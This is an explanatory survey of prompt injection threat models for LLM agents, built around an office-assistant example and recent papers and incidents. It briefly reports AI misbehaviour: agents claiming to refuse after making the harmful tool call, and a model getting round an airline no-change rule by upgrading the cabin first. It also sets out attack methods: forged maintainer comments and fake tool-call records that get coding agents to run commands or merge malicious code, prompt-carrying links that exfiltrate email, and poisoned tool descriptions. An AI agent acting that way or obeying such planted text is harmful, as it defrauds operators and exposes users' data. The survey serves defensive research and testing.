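# Single-channel and multi-channel threat models for prompt injection against LLM agents

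## How an agent reads text, and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model (LLM). The attacker puts text in the model's input, which the model then follows as if it came from someone authorized to instruct it. In a chatbot, the result may be no worse than a silly answer. An LLM agent can send email, change code and move money, so the same attack can do its owner much more harm.

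People who test agents for prompt injection have to decide which text the attacker controls. A channel is, roughly, a path by which text reaches the agent. In a single-channel test, the attacker types the user's messages, and everything the agent's tools return is genuine. In a multi-channel test, the attacker also alters some of what the tools return. In an intermediate case, the user is honest but the agent reads something an attacker has planted, such as an email. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another because of how it takes in text.

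### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. A surrounding program, often called the harness, runs the tools specified in that text and returns the results to the model.

Take an office assistant at a mid-sized company. It reads and sends email, follows the staff group chat, works in the code repository, searches the web and pays invoices. One morning an employee asks it to pay the invoice that has just come in from the printing firm. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request, and an office assistant on the same plan would go through these steps:

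1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the system instructions, in which the company sets out the assistant's job and its limits (say, no payment to a new supplier without a manager's approval), then descriptions of the available tools, then the employee's message.
2. Software turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, and these turn back into text.
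3. That text is either a final reply or a request for a tool call. Here it is a tool call: search the inbox for the printing firm.
4. The harness runs the search and appends the tool result, the body of the email, to the prompt.
5. The model receives the whole prompt again, now longer, and makes its next decision: call the payment tool, with the amount and account number from the email.
6. The harness makes the payment, appends the payment record and queries the model once more. The model writes a short confirmation to the employee, and the loop ends.

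The context is everything the model receives as input at a given step. It holds the company's rules, the employee's request and a stranger's email in one sequence of tokens. Bolin points out that in Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An email from step 4 is therefore still in the context forty tool calls later, unless the conversation nears the limit of the context window (the most tokens the model can handle in one call) and Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

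Step 5 is awkward because the assistant could not have done its job without using an account number that came from outside the company. Telling the model to ignore emails is therefore not a solution. The model has to use the payment details in an email without following the email's instructions about the payment.

Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open protocol to replace the custom connection that each new data source used to need. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. One server might handle email and another payments, and the agent's owner can connect its application to as many servers as they like. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application checks which features a server supports, then requests its list of tools.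 Each entry has a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for its inputs. The application merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model calls a weather tool, the server returns a plain-English sentence about the temperature and wind in San Francisco.

Whoever runs a server thus supplies text to the model both in the tool description, before any call, and in each tool result. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and have to enforce their own guardrails. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications validate results before passing them to the model, but an application can follow the protocol without doing either. By July 2026, the project's main software kits had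 close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

### Why the model cannot simply tell instructions from data

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted some examples using GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked it to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an older kind of security hole.

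SQL is a language for writing database commands. If a website builds a command by pasting a visitor's username into a partly written line of SQL, a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL instead of a name and get the database to execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database never treats the username as part of the command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023, he had added a note to the post in which he called this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

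In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A database executes instructions and stores or looks up data, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so it has no separate place for data.

In modern models, special tags divide the context into roles such as system, user and tool, and developers train the models to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are also tokens, and the model respects their authority only because of its training, since no other part of the software enforces it.

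Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strong the habit is. They wrapped passages of web text in each role's tags in turn and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Since the wording was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The probe scored the model's own reasoning 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. In the last case, it scored the same passages only 2% as user text. In that model, at least, the style of the writing determined who seemed to be speaking, and the tags had little effect.

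Role confusion also predicted the agent's behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time when it measured the most.

Confusion about the speaker is probably only part of the explanation. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents running on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 could often recognise an injection when asked directly, yet acted on malicious instructions in the middle of a task. This finding is compatible with speaker confusion, because a model might flag a familiar-looking attack without having kept track of where the text came from.

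David C concludes that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Classical cases can be fixed, but David C expects some risk to remain permanently with LLMs, and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

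### Jailbreaking

Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking to correct the common use of "prompt injection" for any hostile prompt. He defines prompt injection as requiring an application that combines trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training so that it produces something it was trained to refuse.

An employee who coaxes the office assistant into explaining how to make a poison has jailbroken the model, and the company's instructions had little to do with it. Talking the assistant into paying a new supplier without a manager's approval is prompt injection, because it overrides the company's rule. No model maker trains against paying invoices, since that is harmless in itself.

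Sources differ on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security risks, both classify it that way. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, does the same. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only when the text impersonates a role with more authority. Anyone reading a test in which the attacker types the user's messages should therefore check whether a failure meant a harmful answer or an action that broke the operator's rules, because a model can be good at avoiding one and poor at avoiding the other.

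### Direct and indirect injection

In Goodside's examples, and in the first attacks on real products, the attacker was the person typing. Researchers mostly assumed this until February 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered attacks by someone other than the user. They placed instructions in material that a model would retrieve while working for an innocent user, and called this indirect prompt injection. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

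The move from direct to indirect injection changed the victim as well as the entry point. In a direct injection the user attacks the company that deployed the agent, while in an indirect one an outsider attacks the user, often without ever having access to the agent. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve it. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, imagines an attacker emailing an assistant instructions to find password-reset messages, forward them to the attacker and delete the evidence.

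Ying and colleagues write the distinction down formally. At step $t$ the agent $\mathcal{A}$ chooses a tool call

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t),$$

where $I_{\text{sys}}$ is the system instruction, $I_u$ the user's query, $H_{t-1}$ the record of earlier calls and results, and $C_t$ the outside content the agent has retrieved. A direct injection adds hostile text to $I_u$, and the definition assumes that $C_t$ is empty. An indirect injection adds hostile text to $C_t$, and the definition assumes that $I_u$ is benign. An attacker who writes to both falls outside both definitions.

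The terms "direct" and "indirect" also don't clearly classify a case that Greshake and colleagues describe, in which a user copies text from a web page and pastes it into the chat, unaware that the page's owner has slipped an instruction into it. The injection is direct if classified by where it appears, which is the user's message, but indirect if classified by who wrote it.

### Threat models and attack success rate

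A threat model describes the attacker a defender faces. For prompt injection, it has to specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker can write to, what the attacker knows, and how many tries the attacker gets.

Attackers' goals vary more than test results tend to suggest. Dehghantanha lists seven, including stealing data, running up bills, committing fraud and gaining lasting access. Ying and colleagues treat them all as one goal, an unauthorised tool call. An assistant that never reveals a password might still send the printing firm's money to the wrong account, so a test for password theft is weak evidence about payment fraud.

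The adversary in Ying and colleagues' model has write access to the inputs that reach the agent, but not to the agent itself, its system instructions or the code of its tools. Dehghantanha distinguishes a content provider, who controls one web page or document and can add a paragraph to what the agent reads, from an attacker who has taken over a whole service the agent relies on and can rewrite everything that service returns.

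Greshake and colleagues stress that an injection takes almost no knowledge of the model and little technical skill. Ye and colleagues tested a black-box attack, in which the attacker has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Other attacks search for effective text by approximating the model's gradients. Ying and colleagues describe these attacks as resource-intensive and say they often transfer poorly from one situation to another.

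The number of tries an attacker gets is easy to overlook. Ye and colleagues gave the attacker one delivery and no chance to revise it. Real attackers can try again, which is why Willison calls 99% protection "a failing grade" in security. Some learn faster than others, because a hostile user sees every reply and can adjust, while a stranger who emails the assistant may never find out whether the message had any effect. Repeated failures also leave traces, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign that someone is refining an attack.

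Tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal was carried out by the test's own criterion:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}.$$

Suppose a tester sends the office assistant 200 emails, each meant to divert a payment, and 6 payments go to the wrong account. The measured success rate is 6/200, or 3%, though with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. This is the rate for a single email, not for an attacker who keeps trying. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be $1 - (1 - 0.03)^k$, which is about 78% for 50 tries. Independence is a rough assumption, because resending a failed email may achieve little, while an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula implies.

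The success rate also depends heavily on the attack. In Ying and colleagues' April 2026 tests, with agents on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7, indirect injection succeeded against undefended agents about 2% of the time with one style of wording and 45% with another. In March 2026, Ye and colleagues hid commands in a web page that an agent had to summarise, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a file of secrets. Ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% on every other model. Adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%.

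The attack success rate can also be low because the agent has stopped working. DataSentinel, one of the defences that Ying and colleagues compared, cut the success rate of direct attacks to between 0% and 4%. But it ended the run whenever it detected an attack, and the agents completed almost none of their legitimate tasks.

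## Channels, and who can write to each

When the office assistant searches its inbox, one tool may return a colleague's note and a stranger's advertisement under the same role tag. They deserve different amounts of trust because different people could have written them. A channel is therefore a path by which text enters the agent's context, identified by who can write to it. An attacker compromises a channel by putting text on it. This is easy for some channels, such as a public email address, where anyone can send a message.

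### What a channel is not

A single tool can carry several channels. For example, a payment record has an amount, which the bank's software fills in, and a reference line, where the payer can type anything. A channel can also span several tools. The owner of a web page controls its text whether the agent reads it through a search tool or a browser.

The message role is also a poor guide to who wrote the text, because the harness assigns it based on how the text arrived. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into the chat window, the harness tags it as user text.

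An attack technique is a way of wording or arranging hostile text, such as role play or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 77 techniques separately from what the attacker controls. They build several versions of each test scenario that differ only in what the attacker controls.

Channels also do not correspond one-to-one with people. A dishonest employee can use two channels by typing a request to the assistant and then emailing the assistant from a private address. The staff group chat is a single channel, but perhaps forty people can write to it.

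### Four adversaries

Feng and colleagues' July 2026 paper also supplies a useful notation. In turn $i$ of a conversation, the agent receives a user message $u_i$ and may make several tool calls before it replies. The $j$-th call in that turn, $a_{i,j}$, produces a true result $f_{i,j}$. The agent observes $\tilde f_{i,j}$ ("f-tilde"), which can differ from the true result because all tool traffic in their test system passes through a gateway that can rewrite it. The gateway records the call and both versions of the result.

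In the printing-firm example, $u_1$ is the employee's request to pay the invoice, $a_{1,1}$ is the inbox search, $f_{1,1}$ is the email as stored on the mail server, and $\tilde f_{1,1}$ is the email as the agent receives it.

If nobody has tampered with the result, $\tilde f_{1,1} = f_{1,1}$. An attacker can add text before or after the true result, or replace it altogether. Adding text leaves the legitimate content in place, as a hostile comment on a web page does. Feng and colleagues use replacement to represent a data source that the attacker has taken over completely. Their attacker, like Ying and colleagues', can write to the agent's inputs but cannot change the agent or its tools.

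This gives four adversaries:

- One who controls nothing. Every $u_i$ is honest and every $\tilde f_{i,j} = f_{i,j}$. Testers use this benign setting to check that the agent can do its ordinary work.
- One who controls the user messages only. The adversary writes every $u_i$, while $\tilde f_{i,j} = f_{i,j}$ throughout. This is the single-channel setting.
- One who controls tool results only. Every $u_i$ is honest, but $\tilde f_{i,j} \neq f_{i,j}$ for at least one call. This is the honest-user setting.
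- One who controls both. The adversary writes every $u_i$ and also alters selected results. This is the multi-channel setting.

Feng and colleagues do not test the honest-user setting, so their results do not show how the same agents would handle a planted email while working for an honest employee. Comparing their two attack settings shows only how much tampering helps someone who already controls the conversation. In their tests, it helped only a little on average.

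Taken literally, the notation also doesn't cover most real attacks through tools. When a stranger emails the office assistant, the mail server returns the message faithfully, so $\tilde f = f$ even though the attacker wrote every word of it. In the tests, the gateway inserts text that in practice would arrive by email, chat or web search. To cover these practical cases, $f$ has to mean what the tool would have returned if the attacker had written nothing, which for a planted email is the search result without that email. But nobody can observe this $f$ outside a test, whereas a gateway can check the literal definition by comparing two strings.

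### How other papers use the words

Most papers speak of direct and indirect injection, and they draw the line in different places.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, PayPal and other services. In its indirect threat model, a benign user makes a legitimate request and a third party plants the attack. In its direct model, the user is the attacker and may also plant text through tools. A success rate from the direct model can therefore mix single-channel and multi-channel attacks, and comparing it with Feng and colleagues' single-channel rate would be a mistake unless the two kinds of attack are separated first.

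*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) uses "direct" in a narrower sense. The attacker appends an instruction to the user's input, and the user's own task remains above it. This is closer to tampering with an honest person's message than to a hostile conversation. Nöther and colleagues also study teams of agents in which the attacker controls one member. The messages between agents are another channel, which $u$ and $f$ do not include.

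The meaning of "channel" varies just as much. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) lists three injection channels: web and local content, tool descriptions, and skill files, which are files of instructions that extend what an agent can do. The user is honest in all three cases. Someone who tested just one could reasonably call the test single-channel, but it would have nothing in common with the single-channel setting defined above. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) at one point uses "channel" for the token stream that instructions and data share, and every LLM agent has only one channel in that sense.

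| Source | Attacker writes user messages only | Attacker affects tool results only | Attacker does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | single-channel | not covered | multi-channel |
| Chen and colleagues | direct | indirect (a term that also covers tool descriptions and skill files) | direct |
| Nöther and colleagues | direct (text added to the user's input) | indirect | not covered |
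| Narisetty and colleagues | direct | indirect | no separate term |
| Zhao and colleagues | direct (out of scope) | indirect | not covered |
| Ying and colleagues | direct | indirect | outside both definitions |

### Messages the user did not write

Greshake and colleagues' case of pasted text is hard to class as direct or indirect injection, but easier to place by channel. If an employee pastes in a stranger's email and asks what to make of it, the assistant calls no tool. The stranger's text arrives in the user-message channel $u$, which is therefore compromised even though the user is honest.

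Some defences label each piece of text by its origin and restrict what the agent may do after reading untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these schemes generally trust whatever the user types, so they wrongly label a pasted email as trusted. A filter that scans only tool results would not check the email at all.

A single-channel test covers this entry point, but with a much stronger attacker. Feng and colleagues' adversary can send up to ten messages and adapt to each reply, whereas the stranger has only one passage in one message. Good results in this test therefore give some reassurance about pasted text, at least for the goals tested, but the stranger might still fail against an agent that does badly.

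An attacker can also write the whole message by making a link that carries a prompt in its web address. Many AI assistants accept such links, which let a website offer a button for summarizing its page.

*Reprompt* (2026), a January report by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack of this kind on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's site, and Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session as if the victim had typed it. The prompt directed Copilot to fetch a page from the attacker's server. The server's responses contained further instructions, which could depend on the data Copilot had already sent. The attack started in $u$ and continued in $\tilde f$, so an adversary can control both channels even when the user is honest. Microsoft patched the flaw, which had not affected its enterprise product. In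 June, however, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reported a one-click attack that stole data through Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise.

LayerX, a browser-security company, had earlier found a similar problem in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet read part of a link's address as instructions for its agent. LayerX made test links that caused the agent to send the user's emails or calendar entries to LayerX's server. A simple encoding got the data past Perplexity's check on outgoing information. LayerX reported this to Perplexity on 27 August 2025, and Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact. The attack became public that October under the name CometJacking, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025).

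Some links only fill in the text box, so the user can read the message before pressing Enter. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) found that Copilot Personal's ordinary link parameter worked this way, but that a second, undocumented parameter sent the prompt automatically. (The Reprompt report describes the ordinary parameter as running the prompt at once, so Copilot's behaviour seems to have changed.) Microsoft released fixes in August 2026, eight months after Varonis reported the flaw. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone used it in a real attack.

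Businesses use pre-filled prompts for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's long-term memory. Typically the user clicked a button labeled as a way to get a summary, and the prompt also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

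Training a model to refuse harmful requests is of limited use against these links. An assistant should search its user's email when the user asks, but the same request from a stranger is the first step of a theft, and nothing in the context shows who wrote it. Sending the results to an unfamiliar server is more suspicious, but people do ask assistants to send their information to others. Varonis recommends that vendors treat prompts from links as untrusted input throughout. Vendors can do this because the software that opens the link, unlike the model, has a record of where the prompt came from.

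In a test built around a hostile user, a violation is usually something no user should be able to make the agent do. Fetching the user's own email may not count as a violation, so an agent could pass such a test and still be vulnerable to a malicious link.

### A chat in which everyone is a user

One of Chen and colleagues' test attacks takes place in Slack, a workplace chat service. The attacker posts a malicious link in a public chat room and adds a private message, apparently from a coworker, that vouches for it. The agent reads both through its Slack tool, opens the link and downloads malware. The attack belongs to the honest-user setting because the chat reaches the agent as a tool result.

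A company could instead add the office assistant to the staff chat, with a harness that passes every post to the model as a user message. The same post by the same person would then arrive in $u$. One hostile member can compromise the user-message channel but writes only some of its messages. The single-channel setting, in which the adversary writes all of them, overstates this attacker's control. The honest-user setting understates it by assuming that every $u_i$ is clean.

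The assistant also has to keep track of which user is speaking. If a payment to a new supplier needs a manager's approval, the assistant has to know who posted the word "approved" before acting on it. The name beside each post is therefore a separate channel. If members can choose their own display names, an attacker can forge an approval by switching to the manager's name, but if the chat service takes the name from the member's verified account, the attacker has to break into the manager's account.

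### Tool descriptions

A tool description is neither a user message nor a tool result, and Feng and colleagues' notation has no symbol for it.

Who can write a tool's description depends on where the tool comes from. The agent's developer writes the descriptions of built-in tools, along with the system instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore places tool descriptions in the system prompt and assumes that no attacker can alter them. For a third-party MCP server, whoever runs the server writes the description. Zhao and colleagues warn that a malicious or hacked provider can insert instructions when the tool registers with the agent, and so influence the agent before it first calls the tool. The two descriptions are on different channels by the definition used here, even though they may sit next to each other in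 the context.

A test that alters only tool results does not cover this channel, and agents may be less wary of it. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested five language models without added defences. The models resisted more than 92% of attacks on each of three benchmarks that plant text in web and local content, but an average of 62% on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned MCP tools. The benchmarks use different attacks, so the channel probably does not explain the whole gap.

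### Planted data with no instructions in it

The attacks so far have mostly planted instructions. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, in which the attacker's text need not contain instructions to the agent. The attack works when the text passes for data that the agent has good reason to trust. The user, the agent, the tools and the services behind them are all honest, and the attacker can only write content that a tool will later retrieve, such as an email or a comment.

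Choi and colleagues divide the agent's data into a trusted part $D_T$, which the tool or service generates, and an untrusted part $D_U$, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender field belongs to $D_T$ and the body to $D_U$. Let $I$ be the agent's instructions and $D_A$ the attacker's text, and let $\|$ mean that one text is embedded in another. Ordinary instruction injection succeeds when

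$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

The attacker's text is in the untrusted data, but the model's output is nearly the same as if that text were among the instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

Now the output is nearly the same as if the tool itself had generated the attacker's text.

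The attack imitates the punctuation or tags that tools use to separate records and fields. If the body of an email contains imitations of those marks, the model may read part of it as a second email, from a sender the attacker chose. Older attacks such as SQL injection need exact imitations, because conventional programs read the marks strictly. Choi and colleagues found that language models also accept inexact ones. The attack can work even when the tool has escaped the punctuation, or marked it as ordinary text. Across the six models they tested, it succeeded 31–43% of the time with JSON, a common data format, and 33–100% of the time with data from web pages.

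Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, were vulnerable to a forged comment in a realistic task. The user asked the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in a GitHub discussion, and to follow only the maintainer's advice. The attacker posted a comment containing what looked like another comment from the maintainer, with a command to run. The agents mistook the command for the maintainer's advice and ran it. They all asked for permission first, but the reasoning they displayed also attributed the command to the maintainer.

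In this attack, the compromised channel is the comment body, which anyone could already write to. The author field remains genuine, and the tool returns exactly what GitHub has stored. A tool result thus contains at least two channels, and the attacker uses the open one to imitate the one they cannot write to. A defence that looks for planted instructions will find little. Against the best agent defences that Choi and colleagues tried, instruction injection succeeded less than 1% of the time and agent data injection up to 50% of the time.

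Data injection is a narrower category than lying. If an email from the printing firm gives a false account number, the email is fraudulent but not a data injection, because everyone knows that the body of an email contains only the sender's claims. It becomes a data injection if the body also imitates a separate email in which the finance director approves the payment.

### Forged tool results

The same technique can forge an entire tool call. In another of Choi and colleagues' attacks, a user asks a coding agent to review a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and merge it if it is safe. The attacker writes the pull request's description to imitate the agent's own call to fetch the new code, followed by a harmless-looking result. The agent acts as if it has already fetched the code, so it reviews the imitation and then merges the real, malicious change. This attack worked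 on the same three coding agents.

A user could attempt this in a chat message. For example, an employee who wants to pay a new supplier might type the request and add lines formatted like a record from the company's approval system, showing a manager's consent. Choi and colleagues' attacker cannot write user messages, so their experiments do not cover this version. But Ye and colleagues found that, in at least one model, the style of a passage affected its perceived source more than its tags did, which suggests that the trick would sometimes work.

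Only the user's channel would be compromised. No tool has run, so there is no result to tamper with, and the attack belongs to the single-channel setting even though the agent's mistake concerns a tool. Posing as a tool makes the employee's claim more credible, because the approval system can confirm the manager's consent and the employee cannot, but it does not give the employee any authority to give orders. The forgery is easy to catch outside the model because the harness has a log of every call it has made. Before releasing a payment, the harness can check the log for a genuine approval record or query the approval system directly.

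## An adversary who controls only the user messages

In the single-channel setting, the adversary controls only the user messages. For example, an employee trying to cheat the company that runs the office assistant can type anything into the chat window but cannot alter the mail server, the payment system or any other source the assistant reads.

Genuine tool results help the defender because the assistant can check the employee's claims against them. An agent that fails in this setting often had access to the facts but either didn't look them up or didn't act on them.

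An attacker who controls only the user messages can still get their own words into a tool result. For example, the employee could ask the assistant to save a note, then ask it the next day to read the note and follow the instructions in it. This test would still count as single-channel because the tool would be returning exactly what it had stored.

### What the adversary knows and sees

A real user sees the agent's replies and any effects that reach them, such as a refund arriving in their account. Feng and colleagues gave their automated attacker more information. It starts with the goal of the attack and a list of the agent's tools. After each turn, it receives the agent's reply, the log of tool calls and a summary of what changed in the environment.

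The log matters because an agent may say it has refused after already making the harmful call. A customer in a chat window might believe the refusal and give up, but an automated attacker with access to the log would know the attack had worked. Coding agents often show their tool calls on screen, so the assumption that an attacker can see the log is more realistic for them than for a customer-service bot.

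The adversary may well know what is in the system instructions, too. Airlines publish their fare rules, and an employee can read the company's payment rules in the staff handbook.

### Who is harmed, and what counts as a violation

When the user is the attacker, the attack harms someone else. The victim may be the operator, who loses money on a refund it did not owe, or another customer. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that, in a competition organised by the security company Gray Swan AI in spring 2025, one attack led an agent to disclose another patient's height, weight and diagnoses. The victim may also be someone with no connection to the operator, such as the target of malware that the agent wrote.

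Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to pose as the printing firm and write to its other customers, saying that the firm's bank details have changed. The assistant should refuse this request from anyone, including the chief executive. The company doesn't need a rule against it, because the harm is clear from the request itself.

Next, the employee asks the assistant to pay €4,000 to a new supplier. A manager could properly make the same request in the same words, but when this employee makes it, the assistant should hold the payment until a manager approves it. The assistant therefore has to use the login to identify who is asking and the approval system to check whether an approval exists. This adversary controls neither. A request for a colleague's payslip works in much the same way, except that the violation is giving the employee access they never had, and it is complete as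 soon as the payslip appears on the screen.

AI companies also make some refusals depend on who is asking. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, share one underlying model. In Fable, separate classifiers block high-risk security work such as writing exploits, and an older model answers instead. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use Mythos for this work, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. OpenAI similarly trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

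Business rules are harder to test than harmful acts because a clever agent may find a permitted way round them. In one airline benchmark, the agent was supposed to refuse a customer's request to change a basic economy booking, since the airline does not allow changes to those tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights. Anthropic called this legitimate, as quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025).

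The employee could try something similar by asking the assistant to add the new firm to the supplier list on Monday and to pay an existing supplier on Tuesday. If the company's rule covers only payments to new suppliers, it is unclear whether the assistant has broken it. A tester has to settle such questions before the test because a verifier can check only for a specified outcome.

### Why many messages do more than one

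If the assistant refuses and explains that it cannot pay a new supplier without approval, the employee learns which rule to work around and can rephrase the request. The supplier-list trick splits the task into two steps that each look like routine office work. The employee could also begin with a few honest questions about the firm's invoices, so that the payment request seems to follow naturally.

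Feng and colleagues built this kind of adaptation into their attacker, which rewrites the request when the agent refuses and divides the task differently when the agent uses an unexpected tool. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) found that persistence often worked against customer-service agents. An agent that had rejected a false claim might accept it when the attacker repeated it less conspicuously later in the conversation.

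Extra turns can also hurt the attacker. Nakash and colleagues observed that attacks usually failed once the agent had recognised malicious intent or refused firmly. This is probably because the suspicious messages stay in the context. A real user can often get round this by opening a new chat.

### Why a fixed list of prompts understates the risk

The simplest way to test an agent against hostile users is to send it a fixed list of bad requests and count the refusals. This test is easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't follow up on a refusal, whereas a real attacker would adapt the request and try again.

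Fixed lists of attack prompts also become outdated. OpenAI's static jailbreak test uses prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI warns that this is partly why those earlier models score badly. If a developer trains a new model on similar attacks, a high score may reflect familiarity with them. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also ran a multi-turn test in which the attacker has $n$ attempts and adjusts to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

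Results from the Gray Swan competition suggest that repeated tries greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Participants attacked 22 models, and direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time. The organisers then built a benchmark from a curated set of the attacks. The Decoder reports that, on part of this benchmark, one query produced a violation in 20–60% of cases, depending on the model, and nearly every attack succeeded after ten tries. The single-query rates are probably much higher than 5.7% because the attacks were curated.

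In Feng and colleagues' single-channel runs, the attacker succeeded 90.6% of the time on average, while the agents completed 70.5% of ordinary tasks in the benign setting. They attribute the gap of 20.1 points to the attacker's adaptive messages. But task completion is not an attack success rate, so the gap does not show how much adaptation adds over a fixed prompt. Measuring that would require comparing fixed and adaptive attacks on the same agents with the same goals.

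### Customer-service agents under attack

Nakash and colleagues at IBM made a closer comparison, between customers who plan a deception and customers who simply ask for something forbidden. They started from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to serve it while following an airline's or a shop's policy. The customers in τ-bench are not trying to cheat. The IBM team's version, τ-break, counts an attack as successful only when the agent carries out the specific forbidden action, because the attacker gains nothing if the agent merely fails at the task.

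For the airline, they ran a second agent with no policy at all and listed the actions it took that were absent from the benchmark's correct answers:

$$\Delta\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{free}} \setminus \mathcal{A}_{\text{gold}}.$$

They then checked by hand which of these actions broke the policy in a meaningful way, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. This produced 20 test cases from the 50 original tasks. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before doing anything sensitive, which turned 30 ordinary requests into test cases.

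The attack system, CRAFT, divides the work among four language-model components. One identifies the parts of the policy that block the request, another plans a deception, and a third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning. The fourth talks to the agent for up to 30 turns. For example, to cancel a ticket that does not qualify, CRAFT might have the customer claim to have bought insurance and not mention the fare class.

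The team ran each case four times. The table gives the airline results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both attacker and agent.

| How the simulated customer behaved | Success rate per run | Cases with at least one success in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Direct prompt injection (telling the agent to override its instructions) | 47.5% | 70.0% |
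| Insistence | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain request, with no strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

A customer who made a plain request, with no strategy, got the forbidden action in 42.5% of runs, so a large part of CRAFT's 70% may reflect an agent that was already bad at applying the policy. The famous jailbreak succeeded less often than a plain request. Each figure in the middle column comes from 80 runs, four for each of 20 cases. Direct injection and the plain request differ by only four runs, while CRAFT's lead over the plain request is 22 runs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

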